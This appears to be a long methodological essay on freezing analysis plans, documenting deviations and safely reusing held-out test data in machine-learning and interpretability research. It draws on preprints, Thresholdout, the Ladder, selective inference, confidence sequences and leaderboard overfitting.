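| Integration: wrong minus signs flipped | 18 of 33 (55%) | 15 of 28 (54%) | 33 of 61 (54%) |
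| Integration: correct minus signs broken | 1 of 25 (4%) | 63 of 150 (42%) | 64 of 175 (37%) |

The edit did more harm than good on determinants in the held-out batch, although the discovery batch alone would suggest that it fixes many errors and does little harm. The researchers explain that they chose the correct answers in the discovery batch to help find the layers, not at random. This is reasonable, but it means that the pooled 59 percent does not apply to any natural group of answers. If the batches had been the same size, the same two rates would have given 44 percent. The held-out figure is the better estimate of the damage. The difference also shows a drawback of using separate batches, because it may only reflect how the researchers collected the cases. A random split would almost never produce a gap this large by chance.

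Pooling the discovery and held-out batches affects the interpretation of Mistral. The researchers distinguish layers that always push towards minus from layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Removing an amplifier should also flip wrong plus signs. On determinants, the edit flipped 14 of 20 wrong plus signs in the discovery batch and 7 of 18 in the held-out batch. The researchers write that the held-out result alone understates the effect, and they use the pooled 21 of 38 to group Mistral with the amplifiers. This conclusion therefore rests partly on the cases used in choosing the layers.

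The preprint reports that 70 to 100 percent of errors peak in the last quarter of the network. This figure pools the batches and excludes cases in which the written sign doesn't finish at least 2 points ahead, on the grounds that they contain no decision to locate. For Gemma's determinants, this leaves 116 of 218 errors, of which 72 percent peak late. Gemma's plan counted every held-out error and required a peak at layer 55 or later in the 62-layer network, which gives 43 percent. The claim that all five models decide late is therefore weaker under the frozen criteria. The contrast with Phi still holds, because 92 to 95 percent of Phi's held-out errors peaked late even by its plan's count.

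The standard doses, which went up to 3, flipped at most 4 of Phi's 146 held-out determinant errors when applied to one layer at a time. The researchers then tried doses of 5, 8 and 12 on the discovery cases. They explain that the standard doses were uninformative because Phi's leads are so large. Its median lead on determinants was 17.8 points, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in most batches from Gemma, Llama and Qwen. At a dose of 12, editing one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and editing another flipped 29 of 40 integration errors.

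They label the analysis exploratory and leave the preregistered verdict unchanged. Presenting these flips as confirmation that the edit works would have been the search over strengths that Eftekharizadeh ruled out. The extra doses still narrow the claim. Phi resists the edit at doses up to 3 on the held-out cases, and the later runs suggest that steering it takes a larger dose but is not impossible. Differences between models at an equal dose also partly reflect how large their leads were to begin with.

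The preprint contradicts itself about which layers were frozen for Gemma. The appendix with the scorecard lists layers 55 and 58. According to that appendix, the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60, but the researchers kept the frozen pair for scoring, which led to four near-misses. The main text and another appendix give 58 and 60 as the frozen pair. Gemma's one passed check had 18 flips, which matches the total of the 17 and 1 flips reported for the edit at layers 58 and 60, so that check doesn't seem to have used the pair listed with the scorecard.

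Other results in the preprint support the scorecard's account. The stated rule selects the two late layers that contribute most to the written sign, and layer 55 contributed most in Gemma's discovery errors on both tasks. If the researchers found layer 60 in the held-out data, Gemma's held-out flip rates are not an independent test of that pair. The rates were almost the same in both batches, so any resulting error is probably small. Readers can settle the question by opening the frozen file, which is a good reason to publish it.

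### What a frozen selection still depends on

Freezing a selection also freezes any mistakes in it. Agarwal and colleagues decided in advance to exclude errors whose lead peaked in the first few layers, because they assumed these cases had no late decision to edit. This removed 48 of Qwen's 73 wrong minus signs in the held-out determinants. Their later analysis found that the early peaks in Qwen came from a fixed association between word-pieces, and that all the early cases with a clear final lead settled on a sign in the last few layers. Qwen's flip rate of 6 in 25 therefore describes about a third of the relevant errors. Changing the filter after seeing the results would have been worse, but they could have added an exploratory run on the excluded cases.

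Li and Li's plan had a similar weakness. It limited the damage from an intervention to a share of all the decisions that had been right beforehand, including the many that the method never touched. In one of their earlier experiments, on the model Phi-3.5, the intervention corrected 55 more decisions than it spoiled, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched. Li and Li kept the frozen measure for the verdict but also published a stricter one, which counts damage as a share of only the correct decisions touched. They report that none of their settings would have met a condition based on the stricter measure.

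A frozen comparison can also be too weak. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that could be used to identify the expert's suggested option with high accuracy. In all three seeds, pushing along it changed the explanation more than pushing along a random direction of similar geometry, so the result would have passed if the plan had included only that comparison. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the suggestion, produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

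Finally, the selection depends on the search that produced it. Eftekharizadeh tried several kinds of misleading hint during development and kept the expert's opinion because it changed the most answers. This was legitimate and sensible, since a weak hint would have made a negative result hard to interpret. But because the hint was chosen for its large effect, readers shouldn't expect other hints to have as large an effect. Similarly, a held-out test of the best of forty layers doesn't show how well a typical layer would do, or whether the same rule would pick an equally good layer in another model.

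## Showing that the freeze came first, and reporting changes made after it

The researcher in the forty-layer study now has a plan, a frozen file and a result, and readers of her paper will want to know whether they came in that order. If only her own records support the date of the freeze, the freeze is self-attested. She can provide stronger evidence, but each kind of record answers only part of the question. Some records show that the file has not changed, others show that it existed by a certain date, and very few show that she had not yet seen the results when she froze it.

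### What each record proves

A hash function, which the researcher has already used to divide her statements, can also identify a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one comma in the plan produces a completely different set. If a reader hashes the published plan and gets the value that the researcher announced earlier, it is the same plan. But a hash contains no date, so anyone can write a plan after seeing the results and then hash it.

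A hash is evidence of timing only if somebody else had it before the results existed. A researcher who doesn't want competitors to read her plan yet can post its hash, which commits her to the text while keeping it private. She could cheat by posting the hashes of ten different plans and later revealing only the one that worked, so readers need to know how many she posted.

Many researchers freeze their files with a commit in Git, a system that records successive versions of a project. Each commit includes the hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old version without changing every later hash. But the commit's date comes from the researcher's own computer, and she can set it to any date. If nobody else has copied the repository, she can also rebuild its whole history.

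A public registry such as the Open Science Framework stores a copy of the plan, records the date it was submitted, and can keep the copy hidden for a while. A timestamping service signs a hash of the plan together with the time. Either record proves that the plan existed by that date, but a researcher could still have secretly run the study before then.

Only restricting access to the data addresses that problem. If a colleague keeps the 800 held-out statements and runs the frozen file on them, the researcher can't have seen the results beforehand, provided the colleague is honest and the researcher has no other copy of the statements. This safeguard doesn't work with a public benchmark, because the researcher can always get another copy.

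| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is identical to the one that was hashed | When she wrote it, and what she had seen |
| Private Git commit | The order of versions, if the reader trusts the history | The real dates, and whether she rebuilt the history |
| Public registry entry | This plan existed by the registry's date | Whether results already existed, and whether she followed the plan |
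| Independent timestamp | A file with this hash existed by that time | The same, and how many other plans she stamped |
| Test set held by another party | She could not run the test before the holder allowed it | Other copies of the data, and the holder's honesty |

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) disclose which of their freeze times have independent timestamps. Their preprint reports four preregistered studies of what an automated search for better harnesses improves. A harness is the prompts, token limits and answer-reading code around a model. They give the first study's freeze time as 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026, but state that the freeze times of the first three studies exist only in their private repository and have no independent timestamp. They published the frozen plans with the hashes, so a reader can check that each plan is the file they hashed, but not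 when they froze it. They registered the fourth plan on the Open Science Framework, which recorded the time.

The frozen selection needs a dated record of its own. In their second study, Xu and Chen committed a checkpoint containing the four selected harnesses and the replication results, and logged its hash, before the first call on the test data.

### Software that enforces the order

Researchers can also write software that won't open the test data until the frozen files are in place. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, describes such a program in detail. The preprint is about Ouro, a language model that applies the same layers up to four times and could save computation by stopping early on easy questions. It compares two ways of deciding when to stop: a gate that comes with the model, and a probe that Pagadala trained. The sealed test set had 8,517 questions, and the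 program that ran the test worked in this order:

1. Compare the hashes of the protocol, the frozen settings, the probe and the code with the approved values.
2. Stop if a marker file, a report or a failure record from an earlier run exists.
3. Check the lists of test questions and the file checksums without reading any prediction or label.
4. Create a marker file, in a mode that fails if the file already exists.
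5. Read the test data, apply the frozen settings and write the report, again in a mode that can't overwrite anything.

Pagadala later ran the program again by mistake. It found the marker and stopped before reading the test data, but the failed attempt overwrote the saved console transcript of the successful run. That output now survives only as text pasted into a working conversation. The program could not overwrite the marker or the report, and anyone copying this design should protect the transcript in the same way.

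These checks prevent accidents, but a determined researcher could get around them. Pagadala had already run the test questions through all four loops and stored whether the answer was right after each one. The guarded step only applied the stopping rules to these stored results. A researcher with those results could copy the folder, try many stopping rules with another script, and then run the official program once. They could also delete the marker, or change both the code and the list of approved hashes. Nothing suggests that Pagadala did any of this, but readers have to rely on the researcher's word unless someone else holds the data.

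Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, uses software to protect settings during a long automated search. In this preprint, language models propose trading strategies, test them on past prices and revise them. The search accepts a strategy only if its score exceeds a bar,

B = √V × K(N),

where V is the variance of the scores so far, N is the number of trials, and K(N) is the multiplier for the best of N lucky draws, like the 2.16 for forty probes. The bar estimates the best score that luck alone would produce.

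A search can lower this bar by adding candidates with average scores. Each one reduces √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N) but raises K(N) by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N). Adding fifty of them after the first fifty trials lowers the bar by about 22 percent, so an earlier strategy that had failed might now pass. Gençay therefore set a minimum for V in advance and tested a version in which the bar can never fall.

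Such settings determine what counts as a discovery, so changing one partway through would undermine the result. Gençay froze the protocol with a commit before any run, wrote automated tests that check the frozen settings, and committed an audit before each stage. Every decision in the search can be replayed exactly from its recorded trace. Of the 37 searches that used the bar, 36 ended without a certified strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. The protocol stated in advance that finding no measurable benefit from the bar would be an acceptable result.

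Automated tests catch a setting that someone changes by accident, but not one that someone changes together with its test. Replaying a search shows that its decisions follow from the recorded scores and the rule, but it can't reveal an unrecorded search.

### What a deviation report needs

A deviation is any departure from the analysis plan, including a sensible one. The report of a deviation should cover four things:

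- What changed, with the old and the new rule both stated precisely enough to apply.
- When it changed, relative to the freeze, the start of the run and the first look at the results.
- Who had seen what by then, including partial scores, progress logs and results on related data.
- What the result is under the original rule, next to the result under the new one.

Suppose the researcher tests the model on her 800 held-out statements and finds that 14 percent of the answers are invalid. Her plan allows at most 10 percent, so the result is inconclusive. She then discovers that her scoring script rejects "True." because of the full stop. With the script corrected, only 3 percent are invalid, and the difference is 9.1 points, with an interval from 5.7 to 12.5. That result would count as support.

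The correction is clearly right, but she might never have looked for the error if the first result had pleased her. She should therefore keep "inconclusive" as the registered verdict, report the corrected result beside it as post hoc, and confirm it on new statements. If she had found the error while testing the script on discovery data, she could have amended the plan without making the corrected result post hoc.

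Sometimes nobody can determine what result the frozen code would have produced. In their third study, Xu and Chen made three changes that affected when a search stops or restarts. The frozen code would have ended those searches, and they state that they do not know what it would have selected.

A plan can also provide for mishaps. During the second study, the account that paid for the rented computer ran out of money, and the researchers had to move the work to another graphics card. The plan had a rule for this. They reran 900 calls for each of three models on the new card, got identical outputs, and repeated the interrupted evaluation from the start.

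Researchers may be tempted to adjust the limit when a planned check fails. In one of Pagadala's numerical checks, two ways of computing the same quantity had to agree to within 0.0001, but they differed by 0.000117 on one benchmark. Pagadala kept the limit and recorded a failure. A follow-up at higher precision, with its own limit fixed beforehand, suggested that the difference came from rounding error. Pagadala also discloses running a one-line fix during this follow-up before the study's reviewer had confirmed it.

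Pagadala labels results as confirmatory, prespecified secondary, post hoc or exploratory. One comparison has two labels, and readers need both, because Pagadala planned the test in advance but decided to emphasise it only after seeing the result. It compared the trained probe with a simple untrained rule that stops when the model's answer probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. The probe's advantage was 0.00125 of the computing budget, with an interval from −0.0041 to 0.0065.

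In their fourth study, Xu and Chen did not compute and commit hashes of the rendered inputs before the first call on the replication data, and they classified this as a deviation only once they knew the results. They then labelled every result of that study descriptive, so it makes no confirmatory claim, although its plan was the best dated of the four. They published the analysis report as first produced, together with a version that takes the deviation into account. A missing hash doesn't change any score, but the hashes were meant to show that the inputs were fixed before the run, and nobody can supply that evidence afterwards.

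### Three sealed tests in a row

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) changed their system while running a series of sealed tests. Their preprint is about language models that answer questions using retrieved documents, which may contradict what the model learned in training. In their system, the model outputs the relevant information from its training and from the document, and a small trained classifier, the selector, picks an answer or abstains. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The main comparison is with a plain reader, the same model answering in a single step.

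| Test | Frozen (October 2026) | Data | Selector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6th | WebQSP, CWQ | First version | Mixed; the researchers no longer use it as evidence |
| 2 | 6th and 7th | Mintaka, QALD-10 | Second version | Failed |
| 3 | 8th, 01:28; amended 23:02 | ClashEval, Housing Statute QA | Second version; third added by the amendment | Third version beat the plain reader on ClashEval but not on Housing |

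In the first test, the system beat the plain reader by 6.8 points on CWQ but scored 1.2 points lower on WebQSP, where the interval included zero. Pham Van and Tran later found that their scoring counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. They had trained the selector with the same rule, so it had learned to pick long answers that listed several names. On their development data, a strict rule cut the system's score with one model from 48.9 to 19.2, while other methods moved by only a few points. Because the flaw had favoured their own system so strongly, they probably gave up a favourable result when they withdrew the first test, though they still publish its numbers.

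The researchers analysed why the second test failed. The model's own conclusions were good, but the selector often replaced them with another entity from the model's notes. It did this on 493 Mintaka questions and was right on only 14.6 percent of them. When the researchers removed these entities from the candidates, the score on the same answers rose from 23.9 to 46.5, close to the best competing method. They label this analysis post hoc. It turned Mintaka into discovery data for the next selector, which they evaluated on other data.

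They froze the plan for the third test with the old selector and wrote the amendment about 21 hours later. By then they knew about the scoring flaw. They state that they had looked at job progress and statistics about how the test data were built, but had not read any answer, score or output file from the third test. The amendment added the new selector and another scoring method, and kept the old selector with all its original measures. Both selectors worked from the same saved outputs.

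This is close to how an amendment should be written, because it states what the researchers had and had not seen and preserves the original test. But only the researchers vouch for the dates and the statement. The preprint also prints only the first 16 of each hash's 64 characters. These are enough to catch an accidental change, but someone determined to cheat could use an ordinary computer to find two versions of a plan whose hashes share the first 16 characters in roughly four billion attempts, so researchers should print the whole hash.

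Pham Van and Tran kept the old selector, so readers can see how much the amendment changed the results. These are the system's leads over two competing methods, CK-PLUG and TCR, on ClashEval with the model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Compared with | Old selector, as first registered | New selector, added by the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 2.5 points | 11.1 points |
| CK-PLUG | 3.6 points | 12.2 points |
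| TCR | 17.0 points | 25.6 points |

The abstract reports leads of 12 and 26 points over CK-PLUG and TCR on "preregistered ClashEval". Those are the leads under the amended plan, and under the original plan they were about 4 and 17 points. The researchers also added CK-PLUG to the comparison after freezing the plan, but before reading any output.

After reading the scores, Pham Van and Tran found another flaw. The registered scorer kept only the first item when an answer was a list, and with this model the plain reader usually answered in lists. The plain reader scored −70.2 under the registered rule and −40.2 when the whole answer counted, which cut the new selector's lead from about 41 points to 11. They publish both scores and base their claims on the smaller lead. The correction is easier to trust because it reduces their lead, but they rightly label it post hoc.

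### Whether a new test is another attempt

A researcher who runs sealed tests until one succeeds raises her chance of a false positive, just as she would by trying one layer after another. With three tests of a useless system at the 5 percent level, that chance is about 14 percent. A general claim such as "our method works on outside data" therefore depends on all the tests, including those she has withdrawn. If she expects to need several tests, she can divide the 5 percent among them in advance, for example 2.5 percent for the first, 1.25 percent for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent.

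A narrower claim, such as "this selector beats the plain reader on ClashEval", is different because the new selector had not been through the earlier tests and its design did not use the ClashEval answers. Its lead of 11.1 points is also unlikely to be luck, since the interval runs from 8.4 to 13.6. The lead would still be clearly significant after a correction for three or even thirty attempts.

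The choice of data matters more here. In ClashEval, 89 percent of the documents have been altered to contain a wrong answer, which favors a system that tends to reject documents. With Llama, the new selector falls behind the plain reader once half of the documents are right. On Housing Statute QA, a set of legal questions the models know little about, the selector scored 9.4 points below the plain reader with one model and about level with the other. The published freeze times don't show whether the researchers had seen the second test fail when they chose the data for the third. Anyone judging the results needs to know this, because researchers who have seen where their method fails can pick a test that avoids the problem.

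Pagadala also ran a new test after a disappointing result, but kept the old rule for choosing stopping thresholds alongside the new one. In an early study on development data, the trained probe had to save at least 0.02 more of the computing budget than the built-in gate, but it saved 0.024 less. An exploratory analysis then showed that the probe did better than the gate under a stricter rule. Pagadala preregistered a new study with the stricter rule as the primary comparison and the old rule as a secondary one. On the sealed questions, the probe saved 0.053 more than the gate under the stricter rule and 0.022 less under the old one.

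If Pagadala had tested only the new rule, readers would have seen a success and might have missed the earlier failure. Together, the two results support the more useful claim that the preferred method depends on how the thresholds are chosen. The comparison under the old rule has a weakness, because both methods lost more accuracy than the study allowed on at least two of the three main benchmarks.

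Pham Van and Tran are similarly careful with a fourth selector, which fixes a defect they first noticed on ClashEval. Although they developed the fix on other data, they say ClashEval can't serve as evidence for it.

### Checks for a reader

1. Find out who recorded the freeze date. If only the researchers did, treat it as self-attested.
2. Hash the published plan and the frozen selection, and look for a copy of each hash that someone else held before the results.
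3. Ask who could have opened the test data earlier, and whether the data were public.
4. Compare the abstract with the original plan, including the system, the outcome, the scoring and the methods it was compared with.
5. For each deviation, check what the researchers had seen by then and what the original rule gives.
6. Count all the sealed tests, including failed and withdrawn ones, and check when the researchers chose the data for each.

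## Reusing held-out data under statistical control

The researcher in the forty-layer study needs all 800 held-out statements for her primary outcome. She would then like to reuse them in stage three and, if layer 23 fails, to try another layer on them. Writing and checking another 800 could take weeks. Whether she can safely reuse the old ones depends mainly on whether she can list her tests before she sees any results.

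### Tests listed in advance

Suppose she has five secondary questions for the 800 statements, for example whether the effect persists with a new wording or a weaker push. She writes them down before opening the results, then computes a p-value for each. Three standard procedures set a limit for each p-value, here at the 5 percent level.

| p-value, smallest first | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
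|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 |
| 0.031 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0300 |
| 0.036 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0400 |
| 0.300 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/5. Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg sets each p-value's limit at 0.05/5 times its rank, counting from the smallest. The largest p-value within its limit and all smaller ones then count as significant. The third result is significant under this method, although its p-value of 0.031 is above its own limit of 0.030, because a larger p-value is within its limit.

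Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive among the five tests, at or below 5 percent, however the tests are correlated. Holm never yields fewer significant results than Bonferroni, whose only advantage over Holm is its simple confidence intervals. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Its standard guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation.

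A false discovery rate of 5 percent is reasonable for a screening stage, where a later test will catch most of the errors. Guo and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each task to pick candidate features, then measured their effects on separate prompts. Holm's procedure is better for a claim that nobody will test again before publication.

All three procedures assume that the list is complete. If the researcher ran twenty tests and listed only the five with the smallest p-values, the Bonferroni limit should have been 0.0025, and none of her results would pass. No procedure can correct for tests she omitted or forgot.

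### When one result suggests the next test

Correcting for the number of tests can fail, even when the count is accurate, if the results of earlier tests shape later ones. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, give an example in which a scientist checks many features one at a time, finds that none predicts the outcome, and then combines them. Suppose there are 100 features and all of them are noise. By chance, each has a weak correlation with the outcome in her data. She flips the sign of the features with negative correlations and adds all 100 together, so that the chance correlations point the same way. The combined feature will typically have a correlation about 8 standard errors above zero, so it passes a Bonferroni correction for all 101 tests, which requires only about 3.3.

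The researcher has counted every test, but she based the last one on what she learned about these particular data from the first 100. Statisticians call such a sequence of tests adaptive. Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem either, according to Nakkiran and Błasiok. The remedies below limit how much she learns from each use of the held-out data.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. The researcher can do whatever she likes with the discovery data, which they call the training set, but only the algorithm can read the held-out set. She sends it queries, each asking for an average between 0 and 1, such as the accuracy of a classifier. Before the first query, someone sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B, and the algorithm adds random noise to T. For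 each query it then does the following:

1. If the budget is used up, stop answering.
2. Compute the average on the discovery data and on the held-out data.
3. Add fresh random noise to the threshold and compare it with the gap between the two averages.
4. If the gap is no larger than the noisy threshold, return the discovery average.
5. If the gap is larger, return the held-out average plus a little noise, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for T.

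Suppose T is 0.04, its first noise term is +0.004, and the budget is 10. A classifier scores 0.71 on the discovery data and 0.69 on the held-out data. The fresh noise for this query is −0.007, so the limit is 0.04 + 0.004 − 0.007 = 0.037. The gap of 0.02 is below this limit, so the researcher gets back 0.71, the discovery score she already had. She learns only that the two scores are close, and the budget stays at 10.

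She then combines several layers into a classifier that scores 0.78 on the discovery data but 0.66 on the held-out data. The fresh noise is +0.010, so the limit is 0.054, which the gap of 0.12 exceeds. The algorithm adds noise of −0.003 to the held-out score and returns 0.657, and the budget falls to 9. She now knows that her classifier has overfitted, but she can't tell its exact held-out score because of the noise.

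The proof relies on differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal data. An algorithm has this property if changing any one item in the data barely alters the probabilities of its answers. The answers then reveal little about the quirks of particular statements, so the researcher can't build her next classifier around those quirks.

To test the method, Dwork and colleagues simulated 10,000 discovery items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 variables and a randomly assigned label, so no classifier could truly be more than 50 percent accurate. Their simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the strongest into a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier appeared to be over 63 percent accurate on the held-out set. When the analyst could access that set only through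 Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables were truly correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a tolerance τ of the true value. The number of queries can be enormous, because only those that overfit use up the budget. But the theorem's constants are so large that, for 100 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of failure, it requires about 55 million held-out items. If the researcher had fixed the same 100 queries in advance, about 1,700 items would be enough.

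Dwork and colleagues say the parameters needed for the proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used less noise and a different noise distribution, so it shows that the idea can work but does not test the theorem. With 800 statements, the researcher could use Thresholdout only as a rule of thumb. A threshold of 4 points would also hide discrepancies almost as large as 5 points, the smallest effect she considers worth finding.

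### Pass or fail

Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout gives away even less. The researcher submits a claim with a test, and the only answer is whether the claim passed. She doesn't see the p-value or the score. If she makes at most s attempts and stops after k passes, and a false claim passes any single test with probability at most p, then the chance of accepting any false claim is at most

sᵏ × p.

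For k = 1, this is the Bonferroni correction for s tests, even though she may choose each claim after seeing the previous results. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so she could have written down beforehand what she would try after each failure. In effect, she is working through a fixed list. The argument would no longer hold if she learned that layer 23 had only just failed, because her next attempt could depend on that.

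Each additional pass requires a stricter test and therefore more statements. With s = 20 and an overall limit of 5 percent, each test must use a level of 0.0025 if she stops at the first pass, and 0.000125 if she stops at the second. To keep 80 percent power, she needs about 2.2 times as many statements as for a single test in the first case and 3.3 times as many in the second. Both are still far fewer than she would need if she collected a new test set for each of twenty attempts.

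Nakkiran and Błasiok acknowledge that Dwork and colleagues had already described essentially the same mechanism, except that in the earlier version failures are rare rather than passes. They present theirs as an alternative to preregistering hypotheses, and suggest that a journal could hold the data and return the single-word answers. The researcher still has to specify in advance how she will test a claim and how many attempts she will make. To report the size of an effect, she needs another small held-out set.

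### Leaderboards

On a public leaderboard, many people submit models to be scored on the same test set and see their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, suggest publishing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. In the version without parameters to tune, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two models' scores.

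Suppose a participant whose best classifier gets 70 percent of 800 statements right submits a new one, and only one of the two classifiers is right on 16 percent of the statements. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.16/800), or about 1.4 percentage points. The leaderboard stays unchanged if the new classifier gets 71 percent right, but shows a new score if it gets 72 percent right.

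Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a test set with 4,000 labels. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. On an ordinary leaderboard, the vote soon scores much better than chance, though it is no better than guessing on other items. The Ladder left only a small bias, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it.

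They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that already works. The Ladder's protection depends on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

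| | What the researcher learns | What limits reuse | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout | The discovery average, or a noisy held-out average if the two differ too much | A budget that falls with each overfitted query | Many estimates from a very large test set |
| Generic Holdout | Pass or fail | A fixed number of attempts and passes | A search for one or a few true claims |
| Ladder | A new best score, or no new information | Slowly growing error, and the number of accounts | Competitions where only the best score matters |

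### Correcting for a known selection rule

Sometimes a researcher has only the data she used to make the selection. If she selected by an exact rule, she can calculate a p-value that accounts for the selection. This is called selective inference.

Suppose she kept any layer whose probe got at least 112 of 200 statements right, and one layer's probe got 116. A useless probe gets 116 or more only about 1.4 percent of the time. But she would not be testing this layer if its probe had scored below 112, so she should compare it only with useless probes that also passed the screen. About 5.2 percent of useless probes reach 112, so about 27 percent (1.4/5.2) of those that pass do at least as well as hers. A score of 124 would still be convincing, with a corrected p-value below 1 percent.

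If she keeps only the best of forty layers and their errors are independent, the runner-up's score replaces 112, so a narrow win is weak evidence. More complicated rules need their own mathematics. Nakkiran and Błasiok note that such methods can give tighter results than their own, but only for particular selection procedures and kinds of data. Such methods can't correct for her choosing a layer partly because its scores "looked promising", since nobody can calculate how often she would have had that impression.

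### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers often look at an experiment while it is running and stop when the result seems clear. An ordinary 95 percent interval covers the true value 95 percent of the time when the sample size is fixed in advance. A researcher who checks the interval after every 100 statements and stops as soon as it supports her claim has several chances to be wrong.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. So the researcher can look at the results as often as she likes and stop at any time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to interpretability experiments that produce a score between 0 and 1.

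The simplest confidence sequence divides the 5 percent error among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of 6 × 0.05/(π²n²). These shares add up to 5 percent. With 800 statements, an interval of the same type for a fixed sample size extends 4.8 points on either side of the estimate, and the confidence sequence extends 10.5 points.

A more efficient version treats the test as a series of bets. For each possible true average m, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against m. After each result x, the capital is multiplied by

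1 + λ(x − m),

where λ is a stake chosen from earlier results only. If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The confidence sequence therefore excludes every m for which it has. Suppose the researcher doubts that a success rate is 50 percent and always uses a stake of 0.5. Each success multiplies her capital by 1.25 and each failure by 0.75, so 14 successes in a row bring it to about 22.7. She can stop there and reject 50 percent, even if she had planned to run 800 trials.

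Asiaee tested both versions on circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the model and task from Mahale's study. The score was the share of the model's normal behaviour that returned when the circuit's activations were restored in a corrupted prompt. The circuit with 13 attention heads had an estimated score of 97.2 percent. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that the true score was at least 90 percent, while the simple method needed 1,875.

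The choice between the two methods can change a conclusion. A comparison of two ways of simplifying a small image classifier estimated a difference of 3.3 points. The simple method gave a margin of 6.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance, while the betting method gave a margin of 1.6 points, which is smaller than the difference. The analysis plan should therefore name the method.

Asiaee's procedure also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to break the explanation. If she samples one kind of intervention twice as often as planned, she gives each result half the weight, so the average still reflects the original mix. She also draws some samples from that mix, which prevents any weight from becoming too large. In one test on the image classifier, this approach raised the number of trials needed to confirm a good explanation from 64 to 131, and Asiaee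 found it more useful for discovering failures.

These guarantees cover when to stop and which interventions to sample, for one claim named in advance. A researcher who scans forty components and reports the best still needs to correct for multiple comparisons, and Asiaee suggests Bonferroni. The guarantees also don't determine which score to use. When the interventions on the image classifier were severe, two reasonable measures of agreement gave 67.4 and 57.8 percent. The paper is a single-author preprint with small models, but the guarantees are mathematical and don't depend on its experiments.

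### Whether reuse does harm in practice

Early evidence from machine learning was more reassuring than these warnings suggested. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same test sets for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two standard benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell, but the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the gains had come from overfitting, they should have been smaller on the new tests.

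A study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, summarised in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), also found little sign of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were deeply surprised by such results. Results are more mixed when a model's settings are tuned automatically on validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found at least some overfitting of this kind in about 40 percent of runs.

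Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse did so little damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes it to similarity between models, which tend to make the same errors. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it. The test sets were also large. With 10,000 images and a true accuracy of 75 percent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is only 0.43 percentage points.

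Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, gives more cause for concern. It ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

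To test how much such a choice can raise a score, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If 27 equally good versions had similar margins, the highest score among them would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

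Singh, Nan and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain: about 100 points from 10 versions in its summary of findings, and about 50 points from 20 versions in the text. Not all of this gain is inflation, because the simulated versions differed in quality. They couldn't measure how much Meta gained because they didn't have the scores of its private versions. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose.

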